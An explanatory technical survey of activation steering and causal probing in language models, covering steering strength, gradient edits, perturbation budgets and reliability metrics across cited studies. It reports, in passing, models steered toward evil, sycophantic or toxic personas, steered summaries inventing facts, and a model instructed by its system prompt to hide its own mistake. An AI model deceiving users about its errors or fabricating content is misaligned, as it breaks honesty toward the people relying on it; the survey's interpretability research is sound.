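# How Sensitive Representation Edits Are to Their Settings: Strength, Optimisation Steps and Perturbation Budget

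## What is a representation edit, and what settings does it have?

A representation edit changes a neural network's internal activations while the network runs, without changing its weights. People use these edits to learn what information a model uses or to change what it does. The main settings are the edit's strength, the number of optimisation steps used to produce it, and how far it may move the activation (the perturbation budget). For the most common kind of edit, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) reports that too little strength leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and too much ruins its performance.

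### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Each token's vector is therefore a running total to which every layer contributes, which researchers call the residual stream. The model uses the final value of this total to compute a probability for every possible next token.

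The activation (or hidden state) h is the vector for one token at one layer. In BERT-base, a Google model used in much of the early work, h has 768 numbers and there are 12 layers. To make an edit, the experimenter lets the model compute h at some layer, replaces it with an altered version ĥ, and continues the computation through the remaining layers.

To edit a property, one usually has to find it first, and the standard tool is a probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from activations. The simplest kind computes

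p = sigmoid(θ · h)

where θ is a list of learned weights as long as h, and the sigmoid function squeezes the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe checks how far h lies along it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes of this form to tell true answers from false ones inside LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They fitted one to each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens), and the best reached 83.3% accuracy where guessing gives 50%.

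An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a probe on BERT's activations was 85% accurate at picking out the words that begin a phrase. Deleting that information moved BERT's accuracy at predicting words only from 94.0% to 94.2%, so BERT did not seem to need it for that task.

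### Two uses and a short history

Causal probing tries to determine whether a model uses the information present in its activations. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb is hidden. The experimenter edits the activation so that it represents the subject as plural. If the model's preferred verb then shifts from "locks" to "lock", the model was relying on its representation of number.

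Activation steering uses the same methods for a different purpose, which is to make a model's text politer, safer or more truthful. Understanding the mechanism matters only so far as it helps achieve this.

The two lines of work developed in parallel. In 2019 Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 by adjusting its activations with gradients from a small classifier for a property such as positive sentiment. They described the strength of the adjustment as something the user can set, and warned that unchecked updates lead to unrealistic text. On the analysis side, amnesic probing followed, which deletes a property to see what stops working. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) then introduced AlterRep in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, which switches the property to its opposite value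 instead of deleting it.

Two methods from 2023 made it possible to steer models with few resources. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only two prompts. In one example, Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference during a later run. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". Inference-Time Intervention (Li and colleagues, 2023) shifts selected attention heads towards truthfulness. It raised the Alpaca model's score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

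### Three kinds of edit

Most of these methods come down to adding a vector, projecting a property out, or optimising the activation by gradient.

**Adding a vector.** The formula is

ĥ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The usual recipe for v is a difference of means: run the model on prompts that show the behaviour and on prompts that don't, average the activations in each group, and set v = μ₊ − μ₋. Activation Addition is the special case with one prompt in each group. The vector stays the same for every input, so α carries the whole question of how hard to push.

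Values of α are hard to compare across papers, though. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference by α. Li and colleagues first scale a direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so their α = 15 means fifteen standard deviations. Relative strength, the length of the edit divided by the length of the activation (‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖), gives a fairer comparison.

**Projecting a property out.** Here the experimenter removes the part of h that lies along certain directions. If w₁ to wᵣ are r directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, then

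ĥ = h − Σ (wᵢ · h) wᵢ

and the setting is the rank r, the number of dimensions removed. The method behind amnesic probing, iterative nullspace projection, finds the directions one round at a time. It trains a linear probe for the property, deletes what the probe found, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a probe can do no better than name the commonest answer. Later rounds find directions with a weaker link to the property, so a higher rank removes it more thoroughly and takes more unrelated material along.

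AlterRep reuses these directions. It keeps the projected activation and then adds back the removed parts, all pointing to the side the experimenter wants:

ĥ = h_N ± α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

where h_N is what the projection left. At α = 1, any part that was on the wrong side becomes its exact mirror image; above 1 the edit exaggerates the property. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 with eight directions. This edit has two strength settings, then, and its α multiplies something that differs from one input to the next, unlike the α of a steering vector.

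**Optimising by gradient.** The third kind starts from h and improves it in small moves:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + η gₖ, for K steps

where gₖ is the gradient, the direction in which some objective rises fastest from the current point, and η is the step size. (Several papers write α for the step size, which invites confusion.) The objective is often a probe's log-probability for the wanted value, such as "plural". Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, do without the probe and raise the model's own score for "are" minus its score for "is".

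Step size also means different things in different papers. Khorasani and colleagues multiply the raw gradient by the step size η, so a steep objective produces a long step. Dathathri and colleagues divide the gradient by a power of its length. Canby and colleagues use a version of projected gradient descent that keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η.

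Gradient steps can move an activation far from its original value, so some methods set a perturbation budget ε, the maximum distance the edit may move it. Projected gradient descent enforces this limit by moving the activation back to the nearest permitted point after any step that exceeds it. The fast gradient sign method is simpler and uses the whole budget in one step: ĥ = h + ε · sign(g).

### What a distance of ε means

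What a budget allows depends on how distance is measured, and two measures (norms) are common. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and an edit changed them by 3 and 4. The edit's L2 norm would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 and its L∞ norm would be 4, so a budget of ε = 4 would allow it under L∞ but not under L2. In this two-number case, the L2 budget allows any point in a disc around the original activation, and the L∞ budget allows any point in a square that encloses the disc.

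In two dimensions the difference is slight, because the corner of the square is only about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc. This factor is the square root of the number of dimensions, so it is nearly 28 for a 768-number activation. Canby and colleagues found that ε = 0.112 in the L∞ norm gave the most reliable gradient edits in BERT's final layer. That setting lets the activation move a straight-line distance of up to 3.1.

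| Setting | Symbol | What it controls | Values in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering strength | α | How many multiples of a vector to add | Usually below 15 raw multiples (Turner and colleagues); 15 standard deviations (Li and colleagues) |
| Rank | r | How many dimensions to remove | 0 to 40 (Canby and colleagues) |
| Number of steps | K | How many gradient updates to make | 3 to 10 (Dathathri and colleagues); 30 (Khorasani and colleagues) |
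| Step size | η | How far each update goes | 1 (Khorasani and colleagues) |
| Perturbation budget | ε | How far the edit may go in total | 0.005 to 5.0 in L∞ (Canby and colleagues) |

### The other choices, and how they interact

An edit's other settings are the layer, the token positions and the number of examples used to make the vector or train the probe. Turner and colleagues tried a "weddings" vector at each layer of GPT-2-XL. It worked at the first layer and improved up to layer 6, where more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. Its effect weakened at later layers. They add their vector at a few positions in the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues shift the activations at every token the model generates. The number of examples seems to be the easiest of these settings to choose, at least for truthfulness, because Li and colleagues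 found that the benefit levelled off early as they used more questions to find the direction.

These settings can't be chosen one at a time, because the best value of one depends on the others. When Li and colleagues searched for the best α separately for each way of finding a direction, they got 20 for a difference of means, 15 for a probe's weights and 5 for an unsupervised method. When they edited all the attention heads instead of selected ones, the best α for the difference of means fell from 20 to 5. Comparing the two choices of heads with α fixed at 20 would therefore have tested all heads at a bad setting and selected heads at a good one.

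For gradient edits, some of the interaction between settings is simple arithmetic. If each step moves a coordinate by η, then K steps move it by at most Kη, so a budget larger than Kη has no effect. If the gradient is the same everywhere, as it is for the objective of Khorasani and colleagues at the final layer, K steps of size η add a fixed vector scaled by Kη, so thirty steps of size 1 give the same edit as ten steps of size 3.

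In practice, people choose settings by trying a range of values and plotting the effect against each one, which gives a response curve. The combination they choose is the operating point. They run this search on one set of examples, the tuning data, and report results on a separate set, the test data, because a setting chosen for doing well on certain examples tends to make the method look better on those examples than on new ones. Khorasani and colleagues divide their data into three parts: one to fit and tune the edits, one to train the independent probes used to evaluate them, and one for the final scores.

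### Why sensitivity matters

An edit may fail only because its setting was wrong. Even a perfect steering vector has almost no effect when α is close to zero. In steering, an experimenter who misses this may discard a method that could have worked. In causal probing the mistake is worse, because the experimenter may conclude that the model does not use a property when the edit never properly changed that property.

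A successful edit can also mislead, because a strong enough edit will change a model's behaviour by breaking it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations to remove information about grammatical dependencies (such as which word is the subject of which verb). Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so nearly all of the drop would have happened without targeting grammar, and the result is weak evidence that BERT depends on it. The evidence is stronger for coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and the like), where deleting 264 directions cut accuracy to 61.9% and deleting 264 random ones cut it only to 89.7%.

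Damage can also be subtler. Ravfogel and colleagues ran AlterRep on sentences where their edit should have had no effect. It mostly had none, but errors began to rise there too at α = 8 and, to a lesser degree, at 6. They suspected that the edited activations had strayed too far from anything the model normally produces. In the experiments of Canby and colleagues, gradient edits hurt BERT's accuracy most at budgets larger than the most reliable one. At those budgets the edit changed its target almost completely (high completeness) but disturbed other properties much more (low selectivity), so the largest effect on behaviour was also harder to interpret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the general point that, with powerful nonlinear edits, it is difficult to tell whether behaviour changed because of the target property or because of collateral damage.

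### Sensitivity, variation between inputs, and noise

Results also vary for reasons other than settings. A steering vector at a fixed strength can help on one prompt and have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on another. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this variation across 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found steering more reliable when the individual differences used to compute the vector point in similar directions. This similarity depends on the behaviour and the data, so a better α won't necessarily make steering reliable.

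Random noise is a separate source of variation, which comes from the choice of examples used to build the vector and to test it. The usual remedy is to repeat each experiment with fresh random samples, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) does this five times.

Sensitivity, variation between inputs and noise are easy to separate in principle. Sensitivity is how much the result changes when the setting changes but the inputs and random draws stay fixed. Variation between inputs is how much the result differs across prompts at a fixed setting, and noise is how much it changes when the samples are redrawn at the same setting. Five repeats at α = 15 therefore give a good estimate of the noise at that strength, but don't show what happens at α = 10. Sensitivity and variation between inputs do interact, however. In the mathematical model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the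 strength at which a given word becomes most likely depends on the text before it, so a value of α that suits the average prompt can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

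## What happens to a model's output as steering strength rises?

As steering strength rises, the target concept usually becomes more common in the output, and past some point the text becomes incoherent. Both can happen at once, so a model's concept score can keep rising while its text makes less sense. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model simple enough to solve on paper. For edits that add a difference-of-means vector, they work out how the steering strength, α, affects single words, whole concepts and the language model's overall accuracy.

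### The simplified model

The vocabulary in this model is split into separate groups of tokens, each representing one concept. The paper's illustration uses nine letters: three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek. A context (the text so far) contains letters from only one group, but the next letter may come from any group. Each letter has only two possible probabilities, a higher one after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts. So "b" is as likely after "cca" as after "aab", and less likely after "ABB".

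The network is just as simple. It stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to give every token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. There are no other layers between h and the logits, and training can set each h to any value. The theory also assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data.

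Steering adds αv to h. Because multiplication by W is linear, each token's logit then moves in a straight line as α grows. Its slope, up to a constant that all tokens share, is the token's log-odds M(z): the average log-probability of token z after the positive contexts behind v, minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. The steered probability of z is

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

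where p(z) is the unsteered probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering therefore multiplies each token's original probability by exp(αM) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

### A three-token example

Suppose there are only three tokens. A and B belong to the target concept and C does not, and their logits are

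A = 0 + 2α, B = 1 + α, C = 2

so M is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The table gives the probabilities at four strengths. Its last column is the rise in cross-entropy, the usual measure of a language model's prediction error: the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The column assumes that the true frequencies are the ones at α = 0.

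| α | A | B | C | A and B together | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.335 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.910 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.94 |

Although B belongs to the target concept, its probability rises only until α = 1 and then falls. It falls even though B's logit keeps growing, because A's logit grows twice as fast and the probabilities must sum to one.

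In general, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probability. That average rises with α because steering moves probability onto the tokens with the highest M. In the example, the average is 0.42 at α = 0, exactly 1 at α = 1 and 1.58 at α = 2. B has an M of 1, so its probability peaks at α = 1.

As the steering strength α goes from very negative to very positive, almost every token's probability rises to a peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability rises throughout, and those with the lowest M, whose probability falls throughout. Off-target tokens also peak at a lower α than target tokens. There should therefore be a range of strengths where words for the concept are still becoming more likely, unrelated words are becoming less likely, and no single word dominates. Taimeskhanov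 and colleagues base a two-step rule for choosing α on this idea.

### Why the concept score can rise while the text degenerates

The second result concerns F, the total probability of all the concept's tokens. As α rises, the log-odds of F, log(F / (1 − F)), grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. The first average is always positive and the second is always zero or negative, so F always rises. If the gap between the averages stayed constant, F would follow the standard logistic S-curve exactly. The gap changes somewhat with α, so the curve is a stretched S that still rises throughout.

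So the combined probability of A and B rises from 0.335 to 0.998 without ever falling, even though B has almost vanished by the end. If a model drew every token from the distribution at α = 4, about 19 out of 20 would be A, and the output would mostly repeat one word. It would still get a nearly perfect concept score, because the score counts A and B alike.

Cross-entropy does register the damage. The third result is that, for small α,

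rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (variance of M)

where the variance is over the tokens likely to come next, averaged over contexts. There is no term in plain α because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest error it can reach, and at the bottom of a valley the ground is level. Weak steering is therefore cheap, and the cost then grows quickly. In the example, α = 0.1 adds 0.002 to the cross-entropy and α = 0.2 adds 0.009, about four times as much.

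Stronger steering helps less as the concept's probability approaches its maximum of 1. Going from α = 2 to α = 4 raises that probability by only 0.088 but more than triples the added cross-entropy.

### Very large strengths

The fourth result needs a more realistic model, because it depends on normalisation. Before each main computation, and again before it produces logits, a transformer rescales its activation to a standard length. One common version, leaving out some learned weights, is

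LN(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in h. The direction of h survives and its length doesn't.

As α grows, h + αv turns towards v. If h has length 10 and v has length 1 and is at right angles to h, the sum points halfway between them at α = 10 and is within 6 degrees of v at α = 100. The later layers can't reverse this because they normalise their input too, which limits the size of what they add while αv keeps growing. In the limit the logits are LN(v)Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on h, so the model gives the same distribution over next tokens whatever the prompt was.

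Cross-entropy therefore has to level off in a real transformer. In the three-token example, which has no normalisation, it would keep rising by about 1.6 for each further unit of α.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts: character traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as maths and medicine. They had another model, Gemma 3 12B, write 500 passages in the voice of each concept for the positive side of its vector. The negative side was usually 500 passages that the model being tested had itself written from an empty prompt.

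The bumps were clear when the team plotted the eight tokens most likely at α = 200. Most of them rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising throughout. Steering strongly promotes these words, so the plots are weaker evidence about ordinary words in the vocabulary. The words fit the fourth result, since at that strength they mostly reflect the vector: "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths.

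Cross-entropy also behaved as predicted. The team measured it on a million tokens of web text. In every model, it formed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and flattened at large positive and negative strengths.

The predicted S-curve fit the results less well, and the team describes it as "more often true than false". At each strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts (384 in all) and had Gemma 3 12B mark each one 1 if the concept was present and 0 if it wasn't. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic when steering at early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models.

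They traced some of the departures to two causes. One was that at some strengths the most likely token was a punctuation mark, such as a dash or a full stop, and the text drifted away from the concept. The other was scoring errors by the judge. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of that rise. However, they wrote the stricter prompt after seeing the problem, and they show its effect for two concepts at one layer of one model, so judge error is a better explanation for that dip than for the others.

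The original judge prompt was designed to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A page of "evil evil evil" would pass, so these curves can't show whether the text was still usable. The choice of judge mattered less if the judge could follow instructions. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar curves, while a small base model gave unreliable ones.

### What real models do differently

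Most of the assumptions don't hold for real models. Few concepts have their own vocabulary. Joy comes close, but a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words, which may be why the curves for lying were less clean. Real contexts also mix concepts, and the next word depends on much more than which concept came before.

The theory also assumes that v acts on the logits directly. In a transformer, every layer after the edit reacts to it, and those reactions are not linear in α. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the last layer, the tokens that took over at high strength were the ones with extreme log-odds, as the theory predicts. When they steered middle layers, where later layers could react, the tokens that took over generally did not match the prediction, although they still suited the concept.

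The α² law depends on perfect training. A real model is not at its lowest possible error on every kind of text, so a small amount of steering could reduce its error on some kinds. For example, a vector for medical language might improve predictions on medical notes. The team measured the U-shape as an average over a broad sample of web text.

The theory also covers only the next token after a fixed context. In generation, each steered token joins the context for the next one, so a slightly odd token early can lead to odder ones later. That makes generated text a harder test than next-token probabilities.

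### The trade-off in steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, ran such a test on a practical task. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Their vectors targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. They tried eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles per setting, and measured summary quality by how predictable the text was, how often word pairs repeated, and how closely each summary matched a human-written one.

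To check those automatic measures, they also had a language model grade 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for positive strengths, which push towards simpler language. The last column is the share of word pairs that are distinct, so a low value means repetition.

| α | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
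| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The summaries were already about as simple as they would get by α = 0.5, with almost no damage to the text. Stronger positive steering only made the text worse, and fluency had fallen by more than half by α = 2. Negative steering had more room to change simplicity, which fell to 0.41 at α = −0.5 and to 0.17 at α = −1, where fluency was still 0.94. At α = −2, simplicity was 0.06, but fluency had dropped to 0.38.

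Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. First, the model invents facts that suit the target. In one case, Llama 3.2 1B summarised an article about the airline Finnair, which had faced criticism for denying that it flew over Ukraine. With sentiment steering at α = 1.5, the summary said that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. Then, at higher strengths, the text breaks down into repeated words associated with the vector.

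They also counted contradictions of the source by hand, in 25 summaries per setting. With sentiment steering, the 1B model produced 4 at α = 0, 10 at α = −1.5 and 9 at α = 1.5. The 8B model produced 1, 3 and 4 at the same settings. The samples are small, and the 8B model's counts are low, but contradictions increased with steering in either direction for both models. These summaries can still read smoothly, so a fluency score alone would miss the first stage.

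Target scores didn't always keep rising either. Topic scores, which depend on words typical of a topic, increased up to α = 2 and fell at α = 5 as the text broke down. Toxicity hardly moved in Llama 8B until α = 2, by which point text quality had already dropped sharply, so the toxicity vector didn't work well by itself at any strength. Braun and colleagues attribute the small change in toxicity at lower strengths to the model's safety training.

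### Steering compared with prompting

Braun and colleagues compared steering with simply prompting for a positive summary, using Llama 3.2 1B on news articles and scoring sentiment from −1 to 1. A neutral prompt gave −0.08 and a prompt asking for optimism gave 0.27. Steering gave 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. Steering was therefore about as effective as prompting at moderate strength, and clearly more effective only at a strength where quality tends to suffer. Prompting had a negligible effect on quality at any model size, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did.

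Combining prompting with steering worked best because it required a smaller α. In Gemma 3 12B, a suitable prompt with α = ±0.5 moved average sentiment to about ±0.5, while steering alone needed roughly α = ±1.5 for the same shift. The combination also produced toxic summaries in Llama 3B without the text breaking down completely. Quality still fell at high strengths, and for topic steering it fell faster than with steering alone.

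*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares steering with prompting on seven target modes of question. It builds the edit with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The match to the target rose with the steering strength α for all seven modes, but the score for fluency and format fell when α was large. Prompting did relatively well on two modes and worse than steering on the other five.

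### The trade-off in open-ended conversation

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used steering to undo a bad instruction. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to hide a mistake it had made, or to be dismissive towards someone in distress. Then they added a vector for honesty or compassion, scaled so that α = 1 is the distance between the average good and average bad activation. A judge model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

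At a steering strength of α = 4, honesty rose from 24 to 75, compared with 93 for a model told to be honest. At α = 2, compassion rose from 25 to 78, close to the 81 for a model prompted to be compassionate. Coherence was 89 and 87 respectively, against about 95 for the well-instructed model. These coherence scores are high partly because the team only considered settings that kept at least about 90% of normal coherence, then picked those with the most effect.

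Other measures showed more damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the unsteered model scored 82.2%. At their chosen strengths, the honesty vector lowered the score by about 13 points and the compassion vector by about 7. At higher strengths, the compassion vector pushed the score below 25%, the level expected from guessing. It also lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at α = 4 and above, so the 1,024-token limit probably cut many of them off.

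Some of the damage appeared only over a longer conversation. With the compassion vector at α = 2, repeats made up about 4% of the four-word sequences in a reply at first and about 18% by the ninth turn, so a test on single replies would have missed most of the repetition.

Herbster and colleagues measured how natural the steered replies were by their cross-entropy under the unsteered model with the good system prompt. For compassion, cross-entropy was lowest near the best steering strength, not at zero. This is compatible with the α² law, which describes the error on a fixed body of text. In this experiment the text changed with α, and moderate steering made it more like what a well-instructed model would write.

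One of the team's selective methods edits only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary, and moves each one further the more wrong it is. This kept MMLU within about 3 points of normal for both traits, but honesty reached only 62 and compassion 71. Braun and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. When they stopped steering tokens that already matched the target, steering did less damage but also gave less control.

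### Which measures notice the damage

How harmful a given strength looks depends heavily on the measure. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and sycophantic. A judge model's coherence score collapsed at high strengths, and it fell earlier and faster when they steered towards a persona than when they steered away. But for five of the six personas, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

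Perplexity, the exponential of the unsteered model's cross-entropy on the steered text, also tracked the collapse in coherence poorly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it worsened about equally in both directions, although coherence fell much more sharply in one. Repetition may be part of the reason, because once a word has appeared ten times in a row, an eleventh is easy to predict. Scores on an instruction-following test did decline, but only at strengths above those where coherence had begun to collapse.

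This is hard to reconcile with the large MMLU losses that Herbster and colleagues measured, and with the decline that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found on the same exam as they steered towards evil. The strengths are not on a common scale, so the teams may have tested different parts of the curve. A multiple-choice exam also requires only one short answer, which leaves little room for the text to become repetitive. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model still writes well.

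Izawa and colleagues suspect that much of the incoherence comes from where people steer. They argue that a vector taken from the residual stream includes unrelated material, which a larger α also amplifies. They found three attention heads in each model that account for most of the persona, and steered only those. The models took on the personas with much less loss of coherence, which suggests that part of the incoherence at high strength comes from the choice of location.

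## What does a larger perturbation budget buy, and what does it cost?

A larger perturbation budget, ε, lets an edit change its target property more completely but also disturb other properties more. Canby and colleagues measured both effects in BERT, with budgets from 0.005 to 5.0. In the last layer, their gradient edits struck the best balance at ε = 0.112, but still did a lot of damage to the one other property the team checked.

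Unlike a steering strength, a perturbation budget only limits the size of the edit. The gradients determine the edit's direction and how much of the budget it uses.

### Checking an edit with a second probe

If BERT's choice of verb stays the same after an edit, the output can't show whether the edit failed or BERT doesn't use the property. Canby and colleagues therefore examine the edited activation directly with validation probes, which are classifiers that aren't used to make the edit.

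The separation matters because a gradient edit changes h in whatever way raises one probe's probability for "plural", and some of those changes may exploit quirks of the probe that have nothing to do with how BERT represents number. Such an edit would still count as a success if the same probe were used to evaluate it. A second probe trained on different sentences is less likely to have the same quirks.

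BERT predicts the missing verb in Wikipedia sentences similar to "the boy with the keys … the door". The target property is the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy". The non-target property is the number of the noun just before the verb, when that noun isn't the subject, as with "keys". In English the verb agrees only with the subject, so an ideal edit would change the target property and leave the non-target property alone. The team used 40% of the sentences to train validation probes, another 40% to train the probes behind the edits, and the remaining 20% for testing.

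In ordinary text, the subject's number is correlated with the second noun's. Among the test sentences that have such a noun, it is plural after about 14% of singular subjects and about 29% of plural ones. A probe trained on raw text could therefore use either noun to predict the other's number, and then even a perfect edit of the subject would seem to change the second noun's number too. To prevent this, the team trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two properties are independent.

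In the last layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% accurate for the other noun, but 81.5% of those other nouns are singular, so a probe could score that much by always answering "singular". The scores for collateral damage are therefore less reliable than the scores for the target. The probe may not be the cause, since BERT may keep little information about a noun that the verb doesn't depend on.

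### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Both scores compare probability distributions using the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target. Let p̂ be the validation probe's distribution for the target property after the edit. If the edit is meant to switch the property to a new value, the ideal distribution p* gives that value a probability of 1, and

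completeness = 1 − TV(p̂, p*)

When there are only two values, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to the target value. If the target is plural and the probe assigns it a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

An edit that removes a property has a different goal. Afterwards the probe should find all k possible values equally likely, so

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · TV(p̂, uniform)

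The fraction scales the distance so that the worst possible result scores 0. With two classes, singular and plural, it equals 2. If the probe still gives singular a probability of 0.9 after the removal, the distance from an even split is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

Selectivity measures how far the edit left other properties unchanged. If q is the probe's distribution for the non-target property,

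selectivity = 1 − TV(q after, q before) / m

where m is the largest shift possible from the starting distribution, max(1 − min q, max q). Suppose the probe gives "keys" a 0.8 probability of being plural before the edit and 0.5 after it. The distance is 0.3 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625.

Canby and colleagues average each score over the test sentences and combine the averages C and S into one reliability score, their harmonic mean:

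reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its harmonic mean is almost 0, whereas its ordinary average would be about 0.5.

### The methods and their settings

Three of the study's six methods are gradient edits of a kind that Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, adapted from adversarial attacks on image models. They wanted to address a weakness of linear removal. When Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from BERT's early layers, later layers often recovered it. Davies and colleagues think this is probably because BERT encodes such properties nonlinearly. A gradient edit can target any probe that has a gradient, including a nonlinear one.

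The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If g(h) is the gradient, at h, of the probe's log-probability for the wanted value, each PGD step is

hₖ₊₁ = clip(hₖ + η · sign(g(hₖ)))

Here "clip" means that any coordinate more than ε from its original value is moved back to the limit. Canby and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps. Their third method, AutoAttack, combines several attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. For all three methods, the probe was a small neural network, and the team tried the same 29 budgets in the L∞ norm. Neighbouring budgets differed by roughly 20% up to 0.2 and by about 43% above that.

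The other three methods are linear. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and RLACE both delete directions, and the team tried every rank from 0 to 40. INLP finds its directions one probe at a time. RLACE searches for all of them at once through adversarial training, in which a linear probe learns to predict the property while the directions to delete are chosen to make that prediction fail. AlterRep starts from INLP's directions and then pushes the activation towards the wanted value with strength α.

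### Results in BERT's last layer

The table shows each method at the setting that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | Best setting | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.112 | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | ε = 0.112 | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| AutoAttack | ε = 0.112 | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| AlterRep | α = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| INLP | r = 8 | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
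| RLACE | r = 33 | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

For FGSM, the unrounded scores are 0.8923 and 0.3994. Twice their product is 0.7128 and their sum is 1.2917, so reliability is 0.7128 / 1.2917 = 0.552. The ordinary average is 0.646, which would make the poor selectivity harder to see.

The same arithmetic explains why reliability peaks before completeness does. At ε = 0.112, FGSM has only 0.108 of completeness left to gain. If a larger budget raised completeness to 1 without lowering selectivity, reliability would rise only to 0.571. A drop in selectivity from 0.399 to 0.381 would cancel that gain. Selectivity does fall as the budget grows, so the last gains in completeness do not improve reliability.

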